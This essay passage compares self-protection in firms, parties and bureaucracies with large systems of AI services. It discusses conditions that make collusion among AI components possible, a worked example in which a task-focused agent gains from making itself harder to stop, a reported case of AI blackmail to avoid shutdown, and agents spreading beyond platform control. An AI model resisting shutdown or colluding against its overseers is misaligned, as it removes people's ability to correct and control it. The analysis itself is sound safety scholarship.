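Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed *business combination laws*. A typical raider in the 1980s borrowed heavily to buy a company, then sold some of its assets to repay the loan. The new laws nearly gave managers a veto over such takeovers by making the buyer wait three to five years before selling the assets or merging the company, unless the board had approved in advance.

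The companies themselves often lobbied for these laws. Executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law, and the insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's. In most cases, the company behind the bill thought it might soon be a takeover target. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite research that found that affected firms' share prices fell about 0.5% when the press first reported the laws. This suggests that investors expected to lose from a protection managers had sought in the company's name.

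The laws applied to companies incorporated (legally registered) in the state that passed them, wherever their factories were. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a Delaware-registered company with a factory in New York gained protection and a California-registered company with a factory there did not, although a recession in New York would hit both factories. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared such plants before and after each law, using more than 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

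If managers wanted empires, protected firms should have grown. They did not, and these were the main changes:

- Wages for production workers rose by about 1%, and wages for white-collar staff by about 4%.
- The chance that a firm would close or sell a plant in a given year fell by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of roughly 9%.
- The chance that a plant was new to the firm fell too, by about 1.9 points from an average of about 6.5%. A different statistical method put the fall at just under 1 point.
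- Return on capital fell by about 0.8 points, and plants slipped by about one percentile in the productivity rankings for their industry.

Fewer closures and fewer openings roughly canceled out, so the number of plants, total employment and output did not change significantly, and neither did capital spending.

Bertrand and Mullainathan describe managers who don't fear a takeover as preferring a "quiet life". These managers seem to avoid closing plants, which means laying people off and arguing with unions, and also opening new ones, which means finding a good project and learning an unfamiliar business. They may also pay higher wages to keep the peace with their workers.

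They found one possible sign of empire building at head offices, where employment rose by roughly 8% to 11%. Adding well-paid staff close to the top is a form of empire building, though a more comfortable one for managers than opening new factories.

These results don't necessarily contradict the study of windfalls, which looked at firms with spare cash and failing businesses, where Jensen expected the most waste. The takeover study describes the average manager of a manufacturing firm. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly note that research on acquisitions looks only at managers who chose to buy something, so it includes too many empire builders.

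### Whether the laws mattered

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found much the same pattern, but only in industries with little competition, where profits fell after the laws and wages and overheads rose. In a passage in the blog post *competition and managerial slack* (2009), they report no effect on capital spending, asset growth or acquisitions. Li (2011), in *Productivity, Restructuring, and the Gains from Takeovers*, found nearly the opposite of the quiet life after successful takeovers. The new owners cut wages, jobs and investment in the plants they bought and closed many of the inefficient ones, while output held steady compared with similar plants.

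More recent work casts doubt on the laws as a test. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker 2023) reviews legal scholars' objection that boards already had a better defense, the *poison pill*. A poison pill gives every shareholder except the raider the right to new shares, which makes a takeover far too expensive. A board can adopt one in a day, and the Delaware courts approved them in 1985. If every company could already do this, the later laws gave managers little extra security, and their behavior afterward is weak evidence of what secure managers want.

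Baker also points out a statistical problem. The usual method compares newly protected firms with all others, including firms protected a few years earlier. If a law's effects build up slowly, the earlier group is still changing, and the method subtracts that change from the estimate, which can then have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. This could affect the takeover study, in which the fall in plant closures was about 1 point in the year of the law and 3.5 points two or more years later.

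When Baker reanalyzed the data with newer methods, he found little evidence of a consistent effect on corporate outcomes. But he used company-level measures such as debt, cash and asset growth, while the takeover study's main results came from individual plants. The study's findings on closures and wages may therefore still hold, but I wouldn't put much weight on their exact size.

Neither side of this dispute supports the idea that the typical manager builds an empire. In the older estimates that Baker checked, the assets of firms the laws protected grew about 4 percentage points a year more slowly than those of other firms. If the laws had no effect, they are not evidence for or against the idea.

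Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, measured the number of management layers in firms. Firms add layers after going public, when ownership and management usually begin to separate. An empire builder would do this, but so would a sensible manager of a firm that had become more complicated. Firms reduce their layers after adopting AI and when they face more competition. Ewens and Giroud interpret these changes as firms weighing the benefits of hierarchy against its drawbacks.

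### The iron law of oligarchy

Unions and political parties have no shareholders, and their members usually join for a cause. The German sociologist Robert Michels had belonged to the Social Democratic Party, which was meant to bring democracy to Germany, and he wanted to know why so few people ran it. His book *Political Parties* (1911) proposes the *iron law of oligarchy*, according to which every large organization comes under the control of a small group of leaders, whatever its principles.

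The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Fifty people can settle their affairs in one room. Several hundred thousand can't, so they elect delegates and hire full-time officials.
2. The officials' work requires knowledge of subjects such as election law, accounting and newspaper editing. They learn these on the job, while ordinary members are at work in a factory.
3. The officials become hard to replace. They also control the party's newspapers and funds, and they can win an argument by threatening to resign.
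4. The officials come to depend on their posts. A metalworker who has spent ten years as a party editor has a better income and a higher standing than before, and may no longer be fit for the old trade.
5. The leaders therefore avoid anything that could get the party banned, drain its funds or split it. They put its survival ahead of its aims.

Step 3 resembles Shleifer and Vishny's entrenchment, but nobody has to plan it. The first three steps don't require selfishness. Leaders' personal stake begins at step 4, although officials can also come to treat an organization as an end in itself out of loyalty or habit, which sociologists call goal displacement.

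The Social Democrats were a good test of whether oligarchy could develop in any organization, because they believed in democracy more firmly than almost any other large organization of the time. The party's program called for the end of capitalism, but its leaders grew wary of mass strikes, and in 1906 they agreed not to call one without the trade unions' consent. They had reason to be careful, because the government had outlawed the party's organizations from 1878 to 1890.

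When war threatened in July 1914, the party sent two of its leaders to Zurich with some of its money in case of another ban. A few days later, its members of parliament voted to fund the war, although the party had spent years denouncing militarism. Michels added a chapter on the war to the English edition of his book. The vote looks like step 5, but many ordinary members feared a Russian invasion or shared the patriotic mood. Leaders who did what their members wanted might have voted the same way, so the vote alone doesn't show that the leaders were protecting their posts.

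Michels also concluded too much from one party. A single case can show that oligarchy is possible in an organization committed to democracy, but not that it is inevitable.

### The printers' union and later tests

In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied a large union that did not fit the law, the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. It had two permanent internal parties that competed for the national offices, and its members regularly voted leaders out.

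The researchers interviewed several hundred New York printers to find out why. Printers earned nearly as much as their union's officers and were proud of their trade, so a defeated president could return to the print shop without much loss. Many worked at night and spent their free time together in printers' clubs, where they learned to run meetings and elections. So plenty of members had the skills that Michels thought only officials would have.

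The printers' union weakens the law but supports much of Michels's explanation. Where leaders had less to lose and were easier to replace, they were less able to hold on to power. Lipset and his colleagues did not expect many other unions to be like this one. The case can't show which condition mattered most, because the printers had all of them at once.

Later researchers found that oligarchy can be reversed. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman, in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), studied local unions in northern California, some of which had shifted their focus from serving existing members to recruiting aggressively. The change usually came from new leaders who took over after a crisis, rather than from the old leaders, and the national union and staff who had been activists elsewhere often helped.

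In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested the law on organizations that pay almost nobody: 683 wikis, which are websites that volunteers write and edit. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing administrators undid more of experienced contributors' work. Money can't explain this. The administrators may have enjoyed their status, or they may have believed that they knew best what the wiki needed. The data don't show which motive they had, and the second is closer to the mission account than to self-interest.

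### Whose wish it is

When these firms fought takeovers and these parties avoided risky strikes, the wish for the organization to survive mostly belonged to a few people at the top. San/Bar, one of the 11 firms with windfalls, had dismissed 45% of its employees by the end of the first year after its award. In the year of the award, it had also promised large severance payments to two members of the family that ran it. They collected the money the following year, when the company merged with another, a decision in which most of the staff had no say.

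This makes firms and parties weaker evidence for the inference from organizations to AI services, which assumes that every member is bounded. A chief executive or party leader directs much of the whole, so an organization that follows its leader's wishes is a poor example of narrow parts producing a drive that none of them has. The quiet-life result also weakens the claim that organizations generally seek more resources, because secure leaders may prefer to leave things as they are.

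On the self-interest account, the important question about a large system of AI services is whether anything in it has both a leader's position and a leader's stake. A program that assigns work and computing time to all the others could well have the position. It might become as hard to replace as one of Michels's officials, because only it would hold the information on how the work fits together. But the people who sell and operate the program would still have the leader's stake.

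## Drexler's case that AI services need not acquire drives

On the self-interest account, organizations protect themselves because some of the people in them want something for themselves. Drexler thinks AI services differ from people in this respect. He admires organizations as a way to get large jobs done and wants AI systems to copy their division of labor. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay reviewing two years of his newsletter AI Prospects, he notes that human institutions reached the Moon although nobody in them understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole. He expects AI components to fill the same roles without people's "personal agendas and ambitions". He therefore uses human organizations as a model for arranging the work, but considers them a poor guide to what the resulting system would seek.

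### Tasks that end

In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that practical services don't need open-ended goals, partly on grounds of efficiency. A system with one limited task would waste time and computing power by seeking survival or extra resources, so developers who train it to be fast and use little computing power also train it not to seek these things, or even plan to. He compares this to vehicle design, where a competitive racing car can't carry a busload of passengers because its engineers gave up everything that didn't make it faster.

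Drexler says this argument holds only if the objective has limits in space, time and scope, and penalizes the system for the resources it uses and for its side effects. A deadline alone isn't enough, because a program rewarded for every unit of output would produce too much even on a job that lasted one afternoon.

Somebody also has to find out what users want, choose a system for them, supply it with computing power, check its work and replace it when a better one comes along. In a government bureau, senior managers and the budget office do this kind of work, and they are more likely to ask for growth than the clerk who checks tax returns. Drexler argues that these jobs end too. Developing a new translation system, for example, is a project with a budget and a delivery date. The translation service doesn't need to improve itself, because its developer does that. The developer may be another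 AI service, built by yet another, a regress that Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

Drexler's argument about tasks is least secure for standing duties. Keeping a service supplied with computing power has no end date, unlike buying enough for Friday's run, so it gives whoever does it a reason to care whether the service exists next year. Drexler could divide the duty into monthly tasks, which works if the buyer's score for April depends only on April. But operators have a good reason to lower that score if May runs short, since otherwise nobody prepares for May. If operators do this, the buyer's goal again extends into the future.

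### Many agents are not one agent

The whole system might behave like one large agent with a goal of its own even if every job inside it ends, though Drexler calls the case for expecting this "extraordinarily weak". Theorists usually describe a rational agent by a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. They have no standard way to combine several agents' utility functions into one, and a group of perfectly rational agents can make choices that fit no utility function.

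Suppose three planning services vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores assigned to the plans can match these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Drexler also points out that people can use one member of a group to check another. Someone who distrusts a translation can send it to a competing service for checking. Anyone who treats the two services as one agent is assuming that this option does not exist.

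These arguments work well against the claim that a set of rational agents must merge into a single one, but they do less to answer the worry that a group of services would resist being shut down. If the three services are given a fourth option, switching the whole system off, and all rank it last, the group still goes around in circles over A, B and C but always votes against being switched off. Similarly, two departments that fight over a budget line can agree that the ministry should stay open. A group can resist closure without having consistent preferences about everything, as long as its members all oppose closure. Whether AI services would oppose it depends on their tasks, since a service whose work ends before the shutdown has no reason to rank it last.

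### Conditions for collusion

Members who lean the same way might also cooperate in secret. *Collusion* in this context means that AI components work together toward a goal that the people in charge would reject. The 2019 report considers a plan in which people put questions to several superintelligent systems and use others to check the answers. Critics had objected that all of them might join in the same deception. Drexler lists the conditions that make this easier or harder:

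| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
| A plan that works even if some refuse to join | A plan that fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar actors with shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | One-time decisions that are mostly hidden from the others |
| Common knowledge that all of this is so | Little common knowledge of the strategic situation |

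Drexler thinks that sensible engineering leads to the right-hand column anyway. Designers who want good answers will ask several different systems for proposals and set others to criticize them, and any one critic could expose a deception. They can run a fixed copy of each system that has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't return a favor or punish a defector. They can also tell each system only what its task requires. He later used the name *open agency* for this arrangement of diverse proposers, critics and agents that carry out the chosen plan. In an online discussion, he added that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that designers can deliberately make AI systems diverse so that they will almost certainly fail to coordinate.

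A rough calculation shows how much each condition matters. Suppose a deception involves ten components and each would take part 80% of the time, a deliberately pessimistic figure.

| Components | How many must go along | Chance that the deception works |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated systems | All ten | 11% |
| Five copies each of two systems | All ten | 64% |
| Ten copies of one system | All ten | 80% |
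| Ten unrelated systems | Any six | 97% |

If copies always make the same choice, as assumed in the table, adding copies gives no protection. Adding different systems protects people only if the deception needs nearly all of them to take part, so a critic that the other components can outvote is of little use.

Similarity is probably the condition that real systems are most likely to get wrong, because running many copies of one good model is simpler than maintaining ten different ones. The LessWrong comment *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* contrasts the modular world Drexler described with ChatGPT, whose copies share the same memories and all receive each upgrade. A company could still use Drexler's design, but it would have to choose to pay for a diverse set of models.

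Preventing collusion also doesn't address self-preservation that arises without it. Most people in a ministry don't conspire to keep it open, but as part of their normal work, the press officer publicizes its successes, the budget office asks for next year's money, and the lawyers defend its powers in court.

### Tropisms

Drexler accepts that a large system of services would show tendencies of this ordinary kind. In botany, a tropism is growth in response to a stimulus, as when a seedling bends toward a window. He uses *tropism* for a system-wide tendency that arises from local incentives without any agent that plans it. The report takes the intermediate aims on Bostrom's list and finds a version of each in a system of services:

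| Aim | How it arises locally |
|---|---|
| Survival | Self-driving cars avoid crashes, and owners keep software that is useful and does not disrupt its own operation. |
| Keeping goals unchanged | Security services guard software against tampering, although they also let its owners upgrade or replace it. |
| Better reasoning | Many limited research projects add up to more capable AI. |
| Better technology | Competition pushes separate projects to improve hardware and software. |
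| More resources | Services earn resources by being worth paying for, or obtain them by theft and fraud. |

Drexler says this already happens in the world economy, where companies and other participants pursue all of these aims. He thinks it is a mistake to call the result a "superintelligent will". The market does not weigh plans and pick one, though people sometimes find it useful to talk about what it wants. He also rejects the idea that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these aims better, because it would already have to be an agent to do that.

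Drexler accepts the conclusion of the inference from organizations, that the whole system would tend to survive and gain resources. He denies only that anything in the system would have to plan this, so his view is closer to the inference than his criticism of it suggests.

Drexler also concedes that something more like planning could develop, and he writes that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents. Because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors, he considers it a real concern that harmful agent-like behavior could emerge unintentionally in AI systems. He expects bad interactions among services to be common, which would at least give researchers experience with them, and he calls for study of the conditions that produce agent-like behavior.

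People may also build such agents on purpose, which he considers a particularly difficult problem. One of his examples is a system with internet access and the single objective of bringing as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make sure it does. He also warns that "autonomous corporations" that maximize profit without constraint could create enormous risks.

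### Evolution and engineering

The 2019 report mostly argues that services don't need drives. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, considers where drives come from. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no offspring, so natural selection ties all of an animal's abilities to survival and reproduction. AI developers instead select the model settings that reduce errors on training tasks, the designs that learn efficiently and the training methods that reliably produce useful systems. None of these choices rewards an individual system for continuing to exist.

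Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of farm animals and pets. Breeders selected dairy cattle for usefulness, even though this made them less able to survive alone. The cattle now give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to look after them. He thinks developers and customers do something similar with AI.

The essay also separates memory from self-preservation. Many copies of a system can work independently and receive shared updates based on what all of them have encountered, so the knowledge can persist without any particular copy persisting. Drexler says that a "self" with a drive to preserve itself isn't useful for performing tasks.

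The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes up this argument in *What Does AI Want?*, writing that evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. A language model does nothing when no one is prompting it.

If Drexler is right, a clerk brings a desire for security and status to the job, whereas a translation program has only the tendencies its training produced.

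Drexler acknowledges, though, that training can produce a good deal of self-preserving behavior. Language models learn from text about people who want to stay alive and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context activates them. He calls this the *mimicry channel*. A note to the essay lists further routes: reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in an interactive environment, designs that maintain a persistent goal, and economic pressure on "AI/corporate entities", to which he adds "beware!" He calls the results *contingent agency* because they depend on conditions that developers and governments can change.

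When a reader forwarded the essay to a mailing list, John K. Clark replied that he was surprised Drexler still made this argument after AI systems had resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off. Drexler's account allows for such cases, since a model could learn blackmail from stories about people. But drives that are contingent on training may still be common, because developers routinely train large language models on human writing and commonly add reinforcement learning. The contrast with evolution shows that intelligent systems don't have to want to survive, but it gives much less reassurance about systems that companies build in the usual way.

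The essay also says little about what happens to a system after training. Drexler's own 2019 report points out that software can best avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services. If people keep the systems they would miss and scrap the rest, the systems that survive will be hard to give up. This is similar to selection among organizations, and it can happen without any system wanting anything.

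### Services that run for days

Drexler's argument is easiest to make for a small task such as translating one sentence, but he also applies it to long projects. In the AI Prospects essay, he writes that systems of many components have become dominant and that orchestration, or coordinating those components, has become central. An orchestrating program may break a project into parts, assign them to other programs, check the results and keep notes for days. Drexler sees this as task-focused work that fits his model, because finishing an assignment on time and within budget is still a limited goal.

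A limited goal can still make self-protection worthwhile. Suppose an agent needs 72 hours to move a company's records to a new system, there is a 1% chance each hour that someone stops it, and a half-finished job is worth nothing. Its chance of finishing is 0.99⁷², or about 48%. If it first spends an hour making itself harder to stop, and this cuts the risk to 0.1% in each of the 72 working hours that follow, its chance of finishing rises to 0.99 × 0.999⁷², or about 92%. An agent that cares only about this job therefore has a strong reason to protect itself for three days. A one-minute translation has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being interrupted, so an hour of precautions would not be worthwhile.

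Drexler's distinction between memory and self shows how an agent could avoid a drive to preserve itself. If the agent saves its work every hour and another copy can take over, an interruption loses at most an hour of work, and the task no longer depends on this particular copy surviving. The same was true of the water laboratory with an equally good successor.

Saved work doesn't help if the operators stop the job because they no longer want it done. Drexler answers that a plan can include steps for revising the plan, so a change of mind is part of the task. This is a good answer if the agent's designers count stopping on request as a success. If they count only finished migrations, the gap between 48% and 92% gives the agent an incentive to resist being stopped. Operators who want reliable agents might create that incentive without noticing.

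Others doubt that a system can carry out long tasks without wanting things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published an essay on this point, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). The essay uses "wanting" only for how a system behaves, whatever goes on inside it. Its examples of long tasks include large, novel engineering projects and a long book series with plenty of foreshadowing. A system that can finish such a project has to keep returning to its aim after setbacks, and from the outside this looks like wanting the result. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one participant agreed that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding program tries to supply them. An orchestrating program with a goal, a list of tasks and a record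 of progress comes close to being such a program.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits humanity's solutions to big scientific and engineering problems to tenacious individuals and institutions, and expresses doubt that a mind could match that output without some tenacity. Drexler would probably say that a project can persist while its workers come and go. A construction firm can replace every engineer on a bridge and still finish it, even if none of them tries to keep the job. But the firm itself has to last until the bridge is finished, and it needs money until then. A system that is tenacious about its work therefore has a reason to survive, even if its parts do not.

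*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide on the blog Strange Cities, lists questions on which Drexler says little, including what happens in circumstances where people want agents and how the world he describes could go badly wrong. It also explains that he is describing how people could build AI systems, not quite predicting how they will. His case therefore survives if some companies build something else, but anyone who wants to know how real systems will behave needs to know which designs companies choose.

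### Whether the difference matters to those affected

It may not matter to the people a system harms whether it planned the harm. If data centers push up the price of electricity in a town, residents' bills are the same whether one program decided to expand or a thousand customers each ordered a little more computing. Drexler doesn't claim that tropisms are harmless. In the 2025 essay, he worries most about harm from systems that people select because the systems please them, such as social media algorithms that cause addiction and polarization while doing what their designers optimized them to do.

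Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses Drexler's comparison with ecosystems in a less comforting way. In *Import AI 441*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) predicts that the internet will become a predator-prey ecology of people, AI agents and programs that collect data from websites. An ecosystem can harm its members without having a will. Two weeks later, in *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) discussed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and wondered what would happen once models that anyone can download were good enough to run such agents. He thought people could then no longer control the agents through companies' platforms, and the agents would spread wherever there was computing power to run them. This would resemble a plant's tropism, its growth toward a resource such as light.

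Whether growth comes from local incentives or from an agent's plan matters to anyone trying to stop the harm. If it comes only from local incentives, a government can change it by changing prices, taxes or liability rules, and nothing in the system will have prepared a defense. An agent with a plan would foresee the new rule and try to prevent it.

The distinction between a tropism and a drive is less useful for Drexler's services than for plants, because planning is one of the services on offer. Any company that profits from the system's growth can order a forecast of new regulations and a campaign against them. Each order is a limited task that ends on its due date, but together the orders would give the system much of the foresight that a tropism is supposed to lack. The world economy, which Drexler uses as an example, already works this way. It has no will, but when a government proposes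 a carbon tax, oil companies hire lobbyists to fight it.

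## Officials who want budgets and independence for the sake of the mission

Many officials seem to believe in the work they ask governments to fund, whereas an oil company's lobbyist may fight a carbon tax only because the job pays well. According to the mission account, believing in the work is enough to make an organization protect itself. The director of the water laboratory, for example, had reason to lobby even with no salary at risk.

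### Five kinds of official

Anthony Downs found room for such people in a theory that is mainly about self-interest. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, assumes only that officials look after themselves at least part of the time. His list of what they want begins with power and income but also includes loyalty to an idea, pride in excellent work and a desire to serve the public. Officials differ in which of these matter most to them, which gives five types:

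| Type | What the official mainly wants |
|---|---|
| Climber | More power, income and prestige |
| Conserver | To keep the power, income and prestige already won, with little bother |
| Zealot | The success of one narrow policy, and the power to bring it about |
| Advocate | The success of a broader set of policies or of a whole organization |
| Statesman | The good of society, and some influence over it |

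Borins complains that Downs's obituary in *The New York Times* described all five of his types of official as governed by self-interest. In Downs's account, only climbers and conservers are purely selfish. The other three types mix selfish motives with loyalty to something larger, and what they are loyal to affects the organization.

Downs's example of a zealot is Billy Mitchell, an American general who wanted the country to build up its air power. He was loyal to air power and promoted it in ways that did not help his own organization. In 1921 his bombers sank a captured German battleship to prove what aircraft could do. Four years later he publicly accused the Army's and Navy's leaders of criminal negligence, and a court-martial convicted him of insubordination.

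Downs says the officials he calls advocates judge proposals from inside their organization fairly but take its side in any conflict with outsiders. An admiral of this type might compare submarines and aircraft carriers with an open mind, then resist any plan to give the Air Force money meant for either.

Downs also expects every bureau to defend and expand a "territory" of policy. He thinks this is often sensible, because other agencies can disrupt a bureau's work by making decisions without consulting it. Bureaus also prefer to recruit people who already share their goals, since changing people's deeper goals is difficult and risky. An office may therefore be full of people who share its goals even if such people are rare in the general population.

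### Why committed officials stay

The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer another reason why believers accumulate in government. In their model, from *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), zealots care about policy and slackers care only about pay. The legislature can't tell them apart. Learning the job properly takes effort, and much of the knowledge is worth little to other employers, who pay better than the government. The legislature can't offer a bonus for learning, but it can give officials *discretion*, the freedom to choose the policy within limits.

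Suppose an agency official runs a dam, and the weather will push the river 10 cm above or below its normal level, with equal odds. The legislature wants the river at its normal level, but the official cares about fish and would prefer it 2 cm higher. An official who has not studied the river can't predict which way it will go, so the legislature allows no adjustments and the river is always 10 cm off.

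An official who has studied the river knows whether the weather will raise or lower it, so the legislature does best to allow adjustments of up to 10 cm. When the weather raises the river, the official leaves it 2 cm high. When the weather lowers it, the official would like to add 12 cm but may add only 10, so the river ends up at its normal level. The average distance from the target falls from 10 cm to 1 cm for both the legislature and the official.

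Discretion is therefore worth 9 cm to the zealot and nothing to a slacker. Suppose a novice without discretion would replace any official who left. A zealot who would pay $2,000 a year for each centimeter would then turn down a private job that paid up to $18,000 more, while a slacker would take it.

The model allows two outcomes. In one, the legislature grants no discretion, nobody learns the job and everybody leaves for better pay. In the other, zealots learn the job and try to stay, and slackers do neither. Because slackers never become experts, the legislature never gets what political scientists call *neutral competence*, meaning experts who carry out its wishes without adding any of their own. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can get expertise only from officials who have an agenda.

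In the model, rules that make officials hard to dismiss make zealots more willing to learn the job, because the benefits of learning it come only over several years. Such rules can therefore be useful even though they look like something staff won for their own comfort. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that wages and promotion standards can help too, if they sort zealots from slackers.

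Zealots have less reason to stay when many possible successors share their views, because the policy will be in good hands without them.

Committed officials stay in this model because they control decisions, and the agency's budget plays no part. The model therefore explains a wish for independence better than a wish for growth. It also depends on government paying less than other employers, because slackers would stay too if it paid more. Researchers have long debated whether government does pay less.

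### Independence before money

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who had advised the director of the FBI, came to a similar view by studying agencies. In *The Investigators*, his 1978 book on the FBI and the federal drug agency, he argued that public executives' dominant motive is the desire for autonomy, ahead of budgets, powers or staff. By his definition, quoted in Reason's *Why FBI Directors Want to Be Autonomous and Unaccountable*, an agency has autonomy to the extent that it can act independently of the groups with authority to constrain it. It gains autonomy by building enough goodwill and prestige that attacking it would hurt the attacker.

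Wilson developed the idea in *Bureaucracy* (1989), arguing that agency heads want a clear *turf*, a field of work that is recognizably theirs and has few rivals. He advised them to look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight anyone who tries to take over their own, avoid tasks far from the agency's central one, and be wary of joint ventures.

This view predicts that agency heads will sometimes turn down work and money, which Niskanen's budget maximizer would never do. The policy consultant davekasten, in a review of the book, lists several of Wilson's examples:

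- Officials at the Department of Agriculture tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget.
- The armed services accepted lower budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon.
- Staff at the Social Security Administration, who had cheerfully worked nights and weekends to get pensions out on time, hated having to judge who was disabled enough for benefits. They missed deadlines, and morale collapsed.

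Davekasten concludes that bureaucracies mostly want to keep doing what they already do. According to Law & Liberty, Wilson attributes this to mixed motives, including camaraderie, professional respect, agency norms and the desire to stay out of trouble. The last is selfish, but it is very different from wanting a bigger budget.

### Hoover and the drug laws

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, and he did not want it to enforce the drug laws. A Treasury bureau did that work for most of those years. In 1968 the government moved the work to a new bureau in the Justice Department, which also oversaw the FBI, but Hoover still kept the FBI out. Drug use was rising and politicians were keen to be seen fighting it, so a budget maximizer would have seen an opportunity.

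Accounts give different reasons for Hoover's decision to keep the FBI out of drug enforcement. A 1990s news story reposted on rave.ca says that he "adamantly resisted" the work, and quotes the former FBI official Oliver Revell, who says that Hoover considered drugs a vice and a local problem. Kirkus Reviews' review of Wilson's earlier book, *The Investigators*, mentions Hoover's wish to keep agents away from temptation. Drug agents worked undercover and handled cash, and in the late 1960s investigators found widespread corruption among federal narcotics agents in New York. Davekasten gives a third reason from Wilson, that the FBI could solve a kidnapping but not drug trafficking. However many dealers the agents arrested, others would replace them.

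The methods also differed. FBI agents usually began with a crime that had already happened and looked for the person responsible. Drug crimes had no victim to report them, so drug agents had to arrange a crime, typically by buying drugs through an informer.

This difference continued after Hoover. The government merged its drug units into the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in 1973, and the FBI and DEA later tried joint task forces. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an internal FBI evaluation that found formal joint operations ineffective because the two agencies' methods caused disagreements among their staff. In 1979, the DEA's head told Congress that he and the FBI's director both preferred to cooperate informally.

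The attorney general overrode them on January 21, 1982, and gave the FBI authority over drug crimes alongside the DEA. According to the drug agency's own history, DEA (2026), a committee of senior officials had considered merging the two agencies but settled for a closer working relationship. The DEA kept its name and remained a separate agency, but it lost much of its independence. An FBI man took charge and reported to the FBI's director, and FBI agents replaced several DEA executives. According to the same history, the number of agents available for drug work rose from 1,900 to almost 10,000, though this evidently counts FBI agents who also had other crimes to investigate.

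Hoover's refusal is good evidence that agency heads don't always want the largest budget, but weaker evidence of devotion to a mission. His fame rested on cases his agents solved, so a task with no solution threatened his own standing as well as the FBI's. He also gave up little by refusing, since Congress usually gave him the money he asked for. The FBI was running joint drug operations within a few years of his death, which suggests that much of the resistance had been his own.

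### What the armed services defend

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, described a similar pattern in the armed services in 1974. His book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, now in an expanded edition by Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, uses *essence* for the dominant group's view of what an organization's main work should be. For most of the Air Force's early leaders, this was flying bombers deep into enemy territory. Officers fight hardest for the capabilities closest to the essence. They care much less about other work, and may oppose its growth if it would take people and money from the central task. Air Force leaders were therefore slow to take an interest in transporting troops or supporting soldiers on the ground.

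After the Second World War, the Navy's leaders defended the Navy's essence. The aircraft carrier had replaced the battleship as its principal ship. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy opposed the 1947 law creating a separate Air Force because it feared losing its aircraft. The service chiefs had to negotiate how to divide their roles at two conferences in 1948. The RAND analyst Carl Builder later argued, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Society, that institutional interests shape the American services more than politicians or foreign threats do.

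Most of these officers had spent their adult lives learning to fly from ships or command them. They could sincerely believe that the country needed more of what they did, and their careers also depended on other people accepting that.

### How bureau chiefs won their independence

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asks how some agencies gained independence. The book opens in 1905 with the Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, furious at his defeat by Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Department of Agriculture. Pinchot had quietly persuaded Cannon's colleagues to transfer the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior to the Department of Agriculture.

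Carpenter, as quoted in American Affairs, calls an agency autonomous when it can pursue its agenda even against the opposition of politicians and organized interests. The officials in Gailmard and Patty's model have less autonomy than this. Their legislature gives them discretion because it benefits from doing so, whereas Cannon did not want to give Pinchot anything.

Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron* (2012) explains that Carpenter credits mid-level bureau chiefs with parcel post, the Food and Drug Act and the agricultural extension service, which sent experts to advise farmers. Congress was often indifferent or hostile, but the chiefs succeeded by building a reputation for effective, public-spirited work among groups that had little else in common, such as farmers, academics and businesses. A member of Congress who blocked them risked annoying all these groups at once.

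The Post Office is an example. In 1896 it tried out rural free delivery on a few routes, bringing mail to farmers who had previously had to collect it in town. Farmers who had the service wanted to keep it, and their neighbors wanted it too, so Congress was soon deciding whether to fund something voters already liked. The department later had similar support for parcel post, though the private companies that carried packages opposed it.

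The Interior Department had no comparable reputation. Its Reclamation Service began building dams and canals in 1902 so that settlers could farm the dry lands of the West. The engineers were good at building dams, but they had few ties to farmers and knew less about whether the land would be profitable to farm. When settlers who could not repay the cost of the water complained to Congress, the engineers had few allies to defend them. In 1914 Congress took control of the service's spending.

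Interior's engineers were probably as committed to irrigation as Pinchot was to forests, so commitment alone doesn't explain who became independent. Carpenter's successful chiefs also spent decades working on their networks, which is a lot of planning for one narrow program. They had more freedom to plan than the clerks who sorted the mail, so they are an imperfect example of the bounded member.

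### When the means becomes the end

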